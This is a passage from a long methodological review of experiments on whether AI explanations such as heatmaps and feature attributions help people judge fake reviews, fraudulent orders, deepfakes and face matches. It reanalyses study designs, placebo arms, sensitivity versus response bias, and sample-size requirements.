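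Lai and Tan's random heatmap highlighted words chosen at random. It served as a placebo, a meaningless explanation used to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown something. It gained 0.07, so most of the real heatmap's gain did not depend on highlighting the right words. The best estimate of what the right words added is the remaining 0.03, but the intervals overlap, so they may have added several points or nothing.

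Both heatmaps probably worked by making people follow the AI more. People agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Lai and Tan take this statistically significant difference as evidence that people found valuable information in the real heatmap. But when an AI is right 87% of the time, following it more often raises accuracy even for someone who cannot tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Someone who followed a random 78.7% of its verdicts and rejected the rest would be right 71% of the time, and the real heatmap group was right 72.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the difference in agreement between the two heatmaps would change accuracy by about four percentage points, which is enough to explain the whole 0.03.

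Other results from the experiment fit this interpretation. People with the real heatmap did not follow correct verdicts significantly more often than incorrect ones. Telling people that the AI was about 87% accurate helped slightly more than any explanation did, and even people falsely told that it was 50% accurate did better than those shown only the verdict. The heatmap made these participants more accurate, but there is little evidence that it helped them recognise deceptive reviews. If the AI had been right only half the time, like the weaker of the two face detectors that Boyd and colleagues tested, the same increase in agreement would not have made them more accurate.

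### Predicting where explanations will help

None of the explanations for the book and beer reviews produced a clear gain, which matches what Bansal and colleagues originally found. Highlighting words for both answers made people slightly worse at judging the beer reviews. A gain was also harder to achieve than in the hotel experiment, because every group that had the AI's help saw the AI's confidence in each verdict, which already gives people an idea of when it might be wrong.

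Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the ideal agent to explain the contrast between the two experiments. Without an explanation, people's decisions about hotel reviews were worth only about 0.1 more than a fixed answer, roughly a fifth of the theoretic value. The heatmaps and the similar reviews on their own contained between 26% and 39% of the human-complementary value. For the book and beer reviews, adding an explanation to people's decisions hardly raised the ideal agent's score, except for the top-1 explanations of book reviews.

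They conclude that the calculation would have predicted the lack of benefit before the experiment. This may be right, but they did the calculation after the results were known. The low independent value alone also does not justify their conclusion, because an explanation can still help people read the text better. They attribute most of the potential benefit in the hotel task to this effect. Calculating how much useful information the random heatmap contained would not have predicted the gain from it either.

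Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used a closely related calculation to predict which of two AI models would help people more. They had 421 people estimate the prices of twelve houses, first alone and then with one of the models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that people could not interpret because the researchers had labelled them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". Its predictions therefore contained more information that people lacked, and its calculated complementary value was more than twice as high (4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0). As predicted, it helped people more, but only slightly, reducing their average error by 6.2 points, against 6.0 for the other model.

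For the model with the disguised features, an ordinary SHAP explanation was no better than no explanation. The researchers also tried a version that highlighted the features through which the prediction added most to what people already knew. This version reduced the error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for SHAP alone. The calculation identified the more helpful model and led to a better explanation, but it predicted the size of the benefit poorly. The test also favoured the calculation, because the researchers had built the gap in people's knowledge into the task.

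The same researchers applied their calculation to deepfake videos, using judgments from 5,524 people. A detector's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half of the value in the predictions themselves. Attention to flickering faces could help people more than the detector, and an explanation could point out the flickering. The analysis probably underestimates the total available information value because it covers only the predictions, people's decisions and seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as blur and darkness.

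### What the calculation depends on

All three values depend on the payoffs. Scoring one point per correct answer treats a missed fake and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed fake is five times as bad, the ideal agent should answer "fake" whenever the probability is above one in six. With a prior of 30%, it would answer "fake" for every image unless it had evidence that the image was authentic. An explanation that points out signs of authenticity could be valuable here, and one that points out further defects could be useless.

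When people can't agree on the payoffs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which the agent might switch answers and using the lowest value. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this minimum is always zero, because no evidence can change the decision at the extremes. The method is therefore informative only after someone rules out implausible thresholds.

Participants also need to know the payoffs. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, warn that results are hard to interpret when researchers pay people by one rule and judge them by another. This problem affects the reanalysis of the book and beer reviews, which counts only accuracy, whereas Bansal and colleagues paid five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for exceeding 90% accuracy or a dollar for exceeding 95%. Someone who could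 expect 84% accuracy by following the AI, too low for a bonus, had a reason to risk disagreeing with it.

The ceiling is harder to calculate for images and texts, because hardly any two are identical. If each image occurs only once in the data, an agent that memorises the labels gets a perfect score, which is useless as a ceiling. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar cases into clusters and estimate how common each state is within a cluster. They make the estimates on one part of the data and check them on another. In both reanalyses they rejected any clustering whose score fell by 0.01 or more between the two parts, and kept the best of the others.

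This coarsening discards detail. If a cluster mixes flawless images with images that have one mismatched earring, the ideal agent cannot use the earring, but a careful reviewer can, and may therefore score higher than the ideal agent. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that the ideal agent's score is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if participants also see the coarsened material, but in both experiments they reanalysed, participants had read the original reviews.

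The ideal score is an estimate, and the figures for the hotel reviews suggest that it may be too high. If 0.1 is a fifth of the theoretic value, the theoretic value is about 0.5. Half of the reviews were deceptive, so a fixed answer would score about 0.5, which puts the ideal agent close to 1. The classifier reached only 0.87. Either the reviews contain much more usable information than the classifier found, or the estimate is inflated and the explanations came closer to their potential than the calculation suggests. The behavioural values do not have this problem, because they come directly from people's answers.

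## How should an experiment on usefulness be designed?

How useful an explanation appears from people's behaviour depends on which groups the researchers compare, how they form those groups and what they count as a good score. Poor choices can make a useless explanation look helpful or hide a real benefit.

### The comparison groups

A complete experiment has four groups, or arms. All of them do the same task, but with different information on the screen.

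| Arm | What people see | Mistake that researchers risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The case alone | Recommending an AI that makes people worse |
| Advice-only | The case and the AI's verdict or score | Crediting the explanation with gains that came from the advice |
| Explanation | The case, the advice and the explanation | (This is the arm under test) |
| Placebo | The case, the advice and a meaningless explanation | Crediting the explanation's content with the effect of seeing any explanation at all |

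Some well-known experiments lack the advice-only arm. In a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge when a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with an AI's prediction and its explanation than with neither. But nobody saw the prediction alone, so the result is no evidence that the explanation helped, as *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) points out.

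*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) included both an unaided and an advice-only arm. The AI told two species of sparrow apart by detecting six named features, such as a striped chest, and combining them into a verdict. The list of detected features served as the explanation. The 342 participants were right 73% of the time unaided, 79% with the verdict and 82% with the verdict and the features. The nine-point gain from the verdict and features together was statistically significant, but the six-point gain from the verdict alone was not. The three-point difference between having the verdict alone and having both was not significant either, so the study does not show that adding the explanation improved accuracy.

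The placebo arm is necessary because any explanation can slow people down or make a system look competent. In the hotel-review experiment, even a random heatmap raised accuracy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebo explanations raised trust in a system that recommends healthy choices as much as real ones did. In a puzzle experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on, but solved the puzzles significantly better with explanations they could act on.

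A placebo works only if people take it seriously. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp. The analysts rated the information on the screen much lower than when they had no explanation, although the useful data were the same. A subtler placebo, in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), is a heatmap of whatever stands out visually in the picture, computed without the model. Researchers could also show a real explanation from a different case. The rest of the screen should stay the same in every condition. In the puzzle experiment, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so the explanation wasn't the only difference between the conditions.

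A further arm can test whether another kind of help works better than explanations. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Popular explanation methods made people more confident but made their decisions worse. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents, which does not explain the model, worked better than either the explanations or the model's score alone.

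### Random assignment

If people choose whether to look at an explanation, the conscientious ones will look more often, and they would probably have scored higher anyway. Random assignment prevents this bias by making the groups alike on average, but researchers can make the groups differ again by later excluding people from the analysis.

Bogani and colleagues had another arm in which participants could correct the detected features and see the verdict change. These participants were right 83% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 79% with the verdict alone. But 30 of the 86 never corrected anything, and excluding them raised the figure to 86%, which was just significant (p = 0.049). This comparison is unfair because the verdict-only group still included its less motivated members. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but doubt that it explains the whole result because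 the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel experiment with fraudulent emails. The 83% figure, which includes everyone, is still the safer estimate.

Attention checks can have a similar effect. In the sparrow experiment, 196 people failed at least one check, and 130 of them were in the unaided arm. The people who remained in that arm were probably more careful than average, so the experiment may understate how much the AI helped.

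Researchers also have to randomise which cases people judge before and after training. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after the game, but everyone had judged one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no improvement, although their sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported.

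### Realistic users, cases and time limits

Real users and real cases matter because experts may already know what lay participants learn from an explanation, and beginners may not understand one that experts can use.

The AI should also make mistakes about as often as it does in real use. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the AI was right on 80% of the emails that participants saw, although its accuracy in testing was 92%. When its verdict was wrong, people who saw the detected features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. That 13-point gain adds 2.6 points to overall accuracy if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only about one point if it is wrong 8% of the time.

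Researchers still have a good reason to show extra errors. If an AI is 92% accurate, someone who judges ten emails will see less than one mistake on average, too few to measure over-reliance. Researchers can include more errors, report results for correct and incorrect advice separately, and then weight those results by how often each kind of advice occurs in practice. This is only a partial solution, because people who keep seeing errors may become warier than they would be at work.

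Time limits matter because people with plenty of time may read explanations they would otherwise skip. One of the fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was much less stressful than live work, because analysts had far fewer transactions to review in the time available. Another double-checked the explanations. An experiment with a normal workload would test whether analysts still do so.

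### Two studies of fraud review

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts show how much the design can matter. The analysts review orders for a large online retailer, which uses a model to score each order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. The analysts mainly see the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

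The first is the experiment by Jesus and colleagues with LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The analysts had to approve or reject each order, and half of the orders were fraudulent. They judged 200 orders from the data alone, 200 with the model's score and 300 with each kind of explanation.

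Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with these changes:

- They used the real rate of fraud among reviewed orders, which was 15%.
- Analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but take ten minutes.
- They used 500 orders in every arm.
- They added two placebo arms, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details.
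- They measured the cost of errors in dollars as well as accuracy.

Their cost measure, percent dollar regret, is the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. If an analyst approves a fraudulent $100 order, the measure counts a $300 loss, which allows for penalties and for encouraging further fraud. If the analyst rejects a genuine $100 order, the expected loss is $80, made up of $50 for an even chance of losing the sale and $30 for a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer whose future orders are worth $300.

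| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 | Time per order, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
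| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the 2024 experiment, none of the explanations significantly changed dollar regret, accuracy or the number of escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. They made similar decisions with the placebos and the real explanations. Yet they said they were sure of their decision 27–36% of the time with the real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

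The score itself looked less useful when errors were weighted by cost. It raised accuracy by almost six points but hardly reduced regret, because it mainly prevented wrongful rejections, which cost less than approving fraud. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with 15% fraud, someone who approved every order would be 85% accurate, more than the analysts in any arm. If all orders had the same value, that person would still lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts did. The weights are partly guesswork, but the researchers tried a wide range of them and never found a significant difference between arms.

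### Which changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues made all the changes at once, so nobody can be certain which changes reversed the conclusion. In a longer version of the paper (2023), they suggest that the mix of orders was important. Analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half of the orders are fraudulent.

The published figures rule out some other reasons why the benefit of explanations disappeared in 2024. The cost measure cannot be the reason, because explanations did not improve accuracy either, and nor can the placebo arms, because the real explanations did not beat the score alone. The arithmetic effect of the share of fraud in the sample does not account for it either. If the analysts had caught fraud and raised false alarms at their 2021 rates in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been 77% accurate with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78–80% with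 explanations. The actual figures in 2024 were 77%, 82% and 81–83%.

The two experiments therefore differ most in the advice-only arm. Explanations looked helpful in 2021 because the analysts did so badly with the score alone. The unusual mix of orders may have made them misuse the score, or the low figure may be partly due to chance, since it comes from only 200 decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. If the decisions were independent, SHAP's 8.7-point advantage has a 95% interval from about zero to 18. The two experiments therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and the later one is the better guide to this retailer.

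In both studies, the analysts went through the stages in the same order, with the explanations last, so practice could have affected the comparisons. In the 2024 study, they saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. The researchers suspect that SHAP slowed the analysts more than random features did because the analysts later learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. Varying the order of the conditions between analysts, or mixing the conditions within a session, would have reduced this problem.

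### Sensitivity and response bias

An explanation can make people catch more fakes without making them any better at recognising fakes. Suppose reviewers without an explanation label 60% of fake images as fake (the hit rate) and 20% of genuine images as fake (the false-alarm rate). With an explanation, hits rise to 75% and false alarms to 34%. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

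where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. For these reviewers,

without the explanation: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.095

with the explanation: d′ = 0.675 − (−0.412) = 1.087

One can imagine that every image gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, which is higher on average for fakes. The distance between the two averages is d′, and here it stays at about 1.09. What has changed is the level of suspicion at which reviewers answer "fake". This general lean towards one answer is called response bias, and researchers measure it with the criterion:

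c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It falls from 0.29 to −0.13, which means that the reviewers have become more suspicious of all images.

Overall accuracy can make this shift look like progress or failure, depending on the share of fakes in the test.

| Share of fakes | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 70.5% |
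| 80% | 64% | 73% |

The fraud study contains a similar case in the opposite direction. With LIME, analysts wrongly rejected 8% of genuine orders, down from 12% with the score alone, but they caught only 39% of frauds instead of 49%. These rates give almost the same d′ (1.12 with LIME and 1.16 with the score alone), so the analysts had mostly become more willing to approve orders. LIME had the highest accuracy in the experiment and the highest dollar regret, though its differences from the score alone were small enough to be due to chance.

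Studies of the game *Bad News* also show why the distinction matters. Seabrooke and colleagues describe how two of them re-analysed earlier experiments and found that the game usually made players more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones, without helping them tell true from false. Most of the original studies had reported only average ratings, which make it hard to separate general scepticism from better discernment.

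Greater suspicion is sometimes worth having. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. Applied to fake images, and leaving out any extra reward for correct answers, it becomes

threshold = (share genuine ÷ share fake) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fake)

If 30% of the images are fake and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should answer "fake" only when the evidence is at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine image. The more suspicious reviewers would then make 31 errors per hundred images instead of 26. If a missed fake is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.47. Counting each missed fake as five errors, the same change in behaviour reduces the total per hundred images from 74 to 61. But telling reviewers to be more suspicious might achieve the same reduction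 without any explanation of the AI's decisions.

Estimating d′ for one person is difficult because a hit rate of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of fakes, so someone who catches all ten fakes gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95%. The same method can measure reliance if researchers treat wrong advice as the thing to detect. A higher d′ then means that people have become better at telling wrong advice from right advice, not just less willing to follow the AI.

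### How many decisions and people

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If an explanation raises accuracy from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent decisions they need in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. To detect a rise from 70% to 73%,

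n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,550

The difference is squared, so a rise of 1.5 points would require about four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a skilled reviewer tends to be right again and again. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are. If it is 0.05 and everyone makes 20 decisions, researchers must multiply the total by

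1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

They then need about 6,920 decisions per arm, or roughly 350 people. Asking each person for more decisions helps less and less.

| Decisions per person | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,550 |
| 10 | 515 |
| 20 | 346 |
| 100 | 211 |
| No limit | 178 |

An analysis that treats all decisions as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of its results. Decisions about the same case are not independent either, since an easy image is easy for everyone. An experiment with thousands of people but only ten images reveals little about other images. Bogani and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between items. They also simulated the experiment beforehand to choose its size, and decided on at least 85 people per arm with ten decisions each. That was enough for the effect they had planned to test, but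 by the arithmetic above they would have needed about 400 people per arm to reliably detect the three-point difference between the verdict alone and the verdict with features.

Experts are rarely available in such numbers, so researchers usually have each expert work in every arm on different, randomly assigned cases, as the fraud analysts did. This largely cancels out differences in skill. But with only three analysts, we can infer little about how other analysts would respond, although Amarasinghe and colleagues did recruit everyone who did this job in-house for the partner organisation.

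### What a small null result can show

Many experiments are far smaller than these calculations require. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine, which found that the median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants.

Suppose researchers recruit twice that number, with 20 people in each arm, 20 decisions per person and the same intraclass correlation. If accuracy is the same in both arms, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 points. The researchers can rule out a very large benefit or harm, but not a three-point gain. If the explanation does add three points, they have only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result.

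Any significant results will be misleading. In this example, a difference has to reach almost nine points to be significant, which is three times the true effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that significant findings from underpowered experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and can even get its direction wrong. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see a few impressive gains but not the many experiments that found no significant difference.

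To show that an explanation makes no important difference, researchers have to decide in advance how small an effect would be unimportant, and then show that the true effect is very probably within that range. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, in experiments where language models stood in for human readers. They treated an effect within about five points of zero as unimportant, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small. In a task about judging the error of electricity forecasts, adding a written explanation and its supporting figures to the bare forecast had no significant effect. But the probability that the effect was within the range was only 35%, so the result was inconclusive.

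The 2024 fraud study is stronger but still leaves room for doubt. If its decisions were independent, it can rule out a gain in accuracy of more than about four percentage points from the three explanation methods taken together. It is much less informative about catching fraud, because each arm had only 75 frauds (15 per cent of 500 orders). Even a difference of 15 percentage points in the share that analysts caught could be due to chance. The study found clear evidence that two of the explanations slowed analysts down, and no evidence that any of the three brought a benefit that made up for the lost time.

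## Do explanations make forensic review more accurate?

Forensic reviewers may decide whether an image or video is fake, or whether two photographs show the same person. In experiments on fakes, good AI advice made people somewhat more accurate, but there is much less evidence that adding a heatmap helped. For face comparison, some researchers have measured how faithful heatmaps are, and others have measured how many false matches people catch. The participants in experiments on both tasks were lay people, not trained examiners.

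### AI advice on fake videos

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested AI advice without explanations. They used 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, and a detector that had won a competition against more than 2,000 others. The 304 recruited participants watched each video and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. They then saw the detector's estimated probability that the video was fake and could move the slider again. The share of correct answers rose from 66% to 73%. The study had no control group that revised its answers without seeing the estimate, but people typically spent only three seconds on the revision, so the gain probably came from the advice rather than from further thought.

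The detector alone was right on 80% of these videos, so people would have done better by always following it. They adjusted only 24% of their answers. On the 40 videos that the detector classified correctly, people's answers became 10.4% more accurate on average. On the other ten, where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7% less accurate. Accuracy fell most when the detector was confidently wrong. Outside the main set, it gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% probability of being fake, and one of Vladimir Putin 8%. After people saw these estimates, the share who recognised the fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

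An explanation might have helped by showing people clues they had missed. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such clues in the data from this experiment. They used an ideal agent to calculate how much people could still gain from each of seven video features. A flickering face offered the largest gain. People noticed flicker, and were 24 percentage points more accurate when a fake had it, but apparently gave it too little weight. The detector made better use of flicker than of any other feature, yet people who saw its predictions achieved only part of the possible gain.

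### Heatmaps over generated faces

Boyd and colleagues did test explanations, using heatmaps over still images. They also compared two kinds of detector, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to focus on regions that people consider important.

| What people saw with the face | Ordinary detector (about 50% accurate) | Human-guided detector (about 60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 56% | 56% |
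| Verdict only | 59% | 61% |
| Heatmap only | about 56% | about 56% |
| Verdict and heatmap | about 56% | about 56% |

Human guidance improved the verdicts but did not make the heatmaps useful. The guided detector's heatmaps agreed more closely with the regions that participants marked as the reasons for their own decisions. This may partly explain why the heatmaps weren't useful, because highlighting what people already look at gives them little new information.

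Image size may also have affected the results. Boyd and colleagues reduced every face to 336 by 336 pixels. Guo and colleagues, who catalogued defects in generated faces, report that skin in StyleGAN3 images often contains tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns that become clear only under magnification. StyleGAN3 was one of the six generators in the heatmap experiment, so a heatmap could correctly colour a cheek red even though the participant could not see why.

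The experiment was also a poor test of what a good detector's heatmaps could do. Two-thirds of the images were fake, so answering "fake" every time would have given 67% accuracy, higher than either detector or the participants in any arm achieved.

Boyd and colleagues recruited another 300 people, in groups of 50, to test better and worse advice. These participants saw only verdicts. The researchers made up the verdicts for the 90% and 10% conditions.

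| Share of verdicts that were right | What people were told about the AI's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 57% |
| 90% | Nothing | 63% |
| 60% | 60% (true) | 60% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 61% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62% |
| 90% | 90% (true) | 65% |

People were good at ignoring terrible advice, but they also ignored a lot of excellent advice. Learning that the AI was 90% accurate raised their accuracy by only two points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. It also seems to have made them more suspicious. They caught 65% of the fakes instead of 58%, but cleared only 66% of the authentic faces instead of 73%, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed at about 0.8. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), an experiment with 400 people, likewise found that people depend on a deepfake detector more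 or less according to its predictions and the risk they perceive.

None of the 300 people saw a heatmap, so explanations were not tested with verdicts that are right 90% of the time. That combination is the most useful one for a forensic laboratory to know about.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

*The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* (Brna, 2025), a master's thesis from Brno, randomly assigned 204 people to three groups. Everyone judged the same 60 faces taken from videos, and half of the faces were manipulated. One group worked alone, the second saw a detector's estimated probability that the face was a deepfake, and the third saw the probability and a heatmap. The two detectors used were right on 92–93% of their test images, but Brna selected images for the study so that the detectors were wrong on half of them.

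| Images | Alone | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (mean accuracy) | 66.6% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Detector right (median accuracy) | about 72% | about 78% | about 78% |
| Detector wrong (median accuracy) | 60% | 52% | 57% |

The AI's help made no significant difference overall, which is unsurprising when half of the advice is wrong. On the images in the last row, the five-point difference between the heatmap group and the score-only group was not significant (p = 0.170), so the results don't show that adding a heatmap made a difference. Brna concludes that heatmaps protected people from the detector's errors, because the score-only group did significantly worse than the unaided group on these images and the heatmap group did not. But that conclusion requires a significant difference between the heatmap and score-only groups.

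Another measure, which rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident errors, did favour the heatmap (p = 0.048). The thesis tests many measures, so one result just below 0.05 is weak evidence. The participants, mostly young men, most often rated the heatmap as "slightly" helpful.

Even if the five-point benefit is real, it would make little difference with a detector that is usually right. If accuracy in each row stayed the same and the detector were right on 92.5% of images, people would be correct about 71% of the time alone, 76.1% with the score, and 76.4% with both the score and the heatmap. This is a rough estimate because the thesis included many images on which the detectors had low confidence.

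*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In its online experiment on deepfake faces, with a representative sample of 381 UK residents, visual explanations significantly increased accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance. People given more explanatory information often followed the AI when it was wrong and rejected its advice when it was right.

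As with the hotel reviews, people can become more accurate by following a mostly correct AI more often, even if they get worse at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right on 80 images out of 100, and people follow 60% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. They get 48 + 12 = 60 images right. If an explanation leads them to follow 75% of the correct verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones, they get 60 + 8 = 68 right. If the AI had been right on only 50 images, the same change would have lowered their score from 60 to 57.5.

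The UK result may therefore differ from the other two because of how often the AI was right. In the experiment by Boyd and colleagues, the heatmap made people agree more with a bad detector, and their accuracy fell. In the Brno experiment, people agreed with the detector about as often with the heatmap (61%) as without it (63%), and their accuracy hardly changed.

### Exaggerating the defect

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested a system that makes artefacts in fake videos easier to see instead of only marking where they are. It predicts which parts of a video contain artefacts that people could notice, and amplifies the motion there until the face ripples and warps.

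People caught 73% of ordinary deepfakes and 95% of amplified ones. When only a fifth of the videos were fake, they still caught 95% of the amplified ones but only 55% of the ordinary ones, mainly because they became less willing to answer "fake". This matters for forensic work in which fakes are rare. However, participants found out after every video whether they had been right, so they could soon learn that a rippling face meant a fake. The amplification then simply marked the video as fake, and any other obvious signal might have worked as well.

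A second experiment, with 298 people, made a fairer comparison, between the amplified video and a verdict in words. Participants gave their own judgment, saw one or the other, and could then revise. The two were equally effective on easy fakes, but people were more accurate with the amplified video on medium and difficult ones. They revised their answers more often after seeing the amplified video, though not by larger amounts.

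The researchers used the true labels in this second experiment, so the advice was always right and a more persuasive display could only help. A real system would sometimes distort a genuine face, and people might find a visibly warping face harder to dismiss than a line of text. Testing this would require videos that the system gets wrong.

| Experiment | Material | Share of fakes | AI was right on | Explanation compared with |
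|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Short videos | 50% | 80% | (No explanation) |
| Boyd and colleagues | Wholly generated faces | 67% | 50% or 60% | Verdict alone |
| Brna | Faces from manipulated videos | 50% | 50% | Score alone |
| Josephs and colleagues, second experiment | Face videos | 50% | 100% | Verdict in words |

The three experiments in the table that tested explanations used an AI that was either wrong on at least 40% of the cases or never wrong. The error rate of a tool that a laboratory would buy is probably somewhere in between.

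### Scoring face-recognition heatmaps without people

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. A heatmap is supposed to mark the parts of the face that produced the match, but this is hard to check because nobody knows which parts the system used.

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, got around this by creating cases with a known answer. Their "inpainting game" works like this:

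1. Take two photographs of the same person.
2. Repaint one feature, such as the nose, in both photographs. This creates a lookalike who differs from the original person only in the nose.
3. Check that the recognition system treats the lookalike as a different person, and discard the case if it does not.
4. Give the heatmap method the first original photograph, the second original and the repainted version of the second. The method has to mark the parts of the first photograph that fit the real person better than the lookalike.
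5. Replace the marked pixels with those from the repainted first photograph, which the method has not seen. If the system now identifies the face as the lookalike, the method has found pixels that matter.

Marking the whole face would always succeed at the last step, so the score also depends on how many unchanged pixels the method marks. The best method, DISE, covers small patches of the face and measures how the similarity changes. On one recognition network, it switched the identity in 44% of cases while wrongly marking 1% of the unchanged pixels, and in 82% of cases while wrongly marking 5%. At the same rates of wrong marking, the older methods switched the identity in at most 17% and 63% of cases.

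The game tests faithfulness well and costs far less than an experiment with people. But it covers only changes that the system detects, which for this network were 543 out of 3,648. The changes are also much neater than the differences between real lookalikes, which, as Williford and colleagues point out, are rarely confined to one feature.

A method could also win the game and still not help an examiner. When Williford and colleagues looked at heatmaps for unaltered photographs, they found no evidence that the systems used scars, moles or other local marks, which professional examiners do use. A faithful heatmap could therefore draw an examiner's attention away from some of the best evidence. An examiner who understood this limitation might instead use the heatmap to see which parts of the face the system did not use.

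### Catching false matches

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people catch a recognition system's mistakes when they are given no explanation. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons. From these they picked pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match at three levels of strictness. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the algorithm scores the remaining pairs as more similar.

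The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers. Each judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". They accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. People were thus less likely to catch the errors that remained at the settings meant for high-security uses.

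The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. In practice, true matches may far outnumber false ones, so most rejections could be mistakes. Among 1,000 matches of which 10 are false, reviewers with these error rates would catch about eight of the false matches and reject about 330 true ones. The actual number of true matches rejected would probably be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues used the true pairs that the algorithms had scored as least similar.

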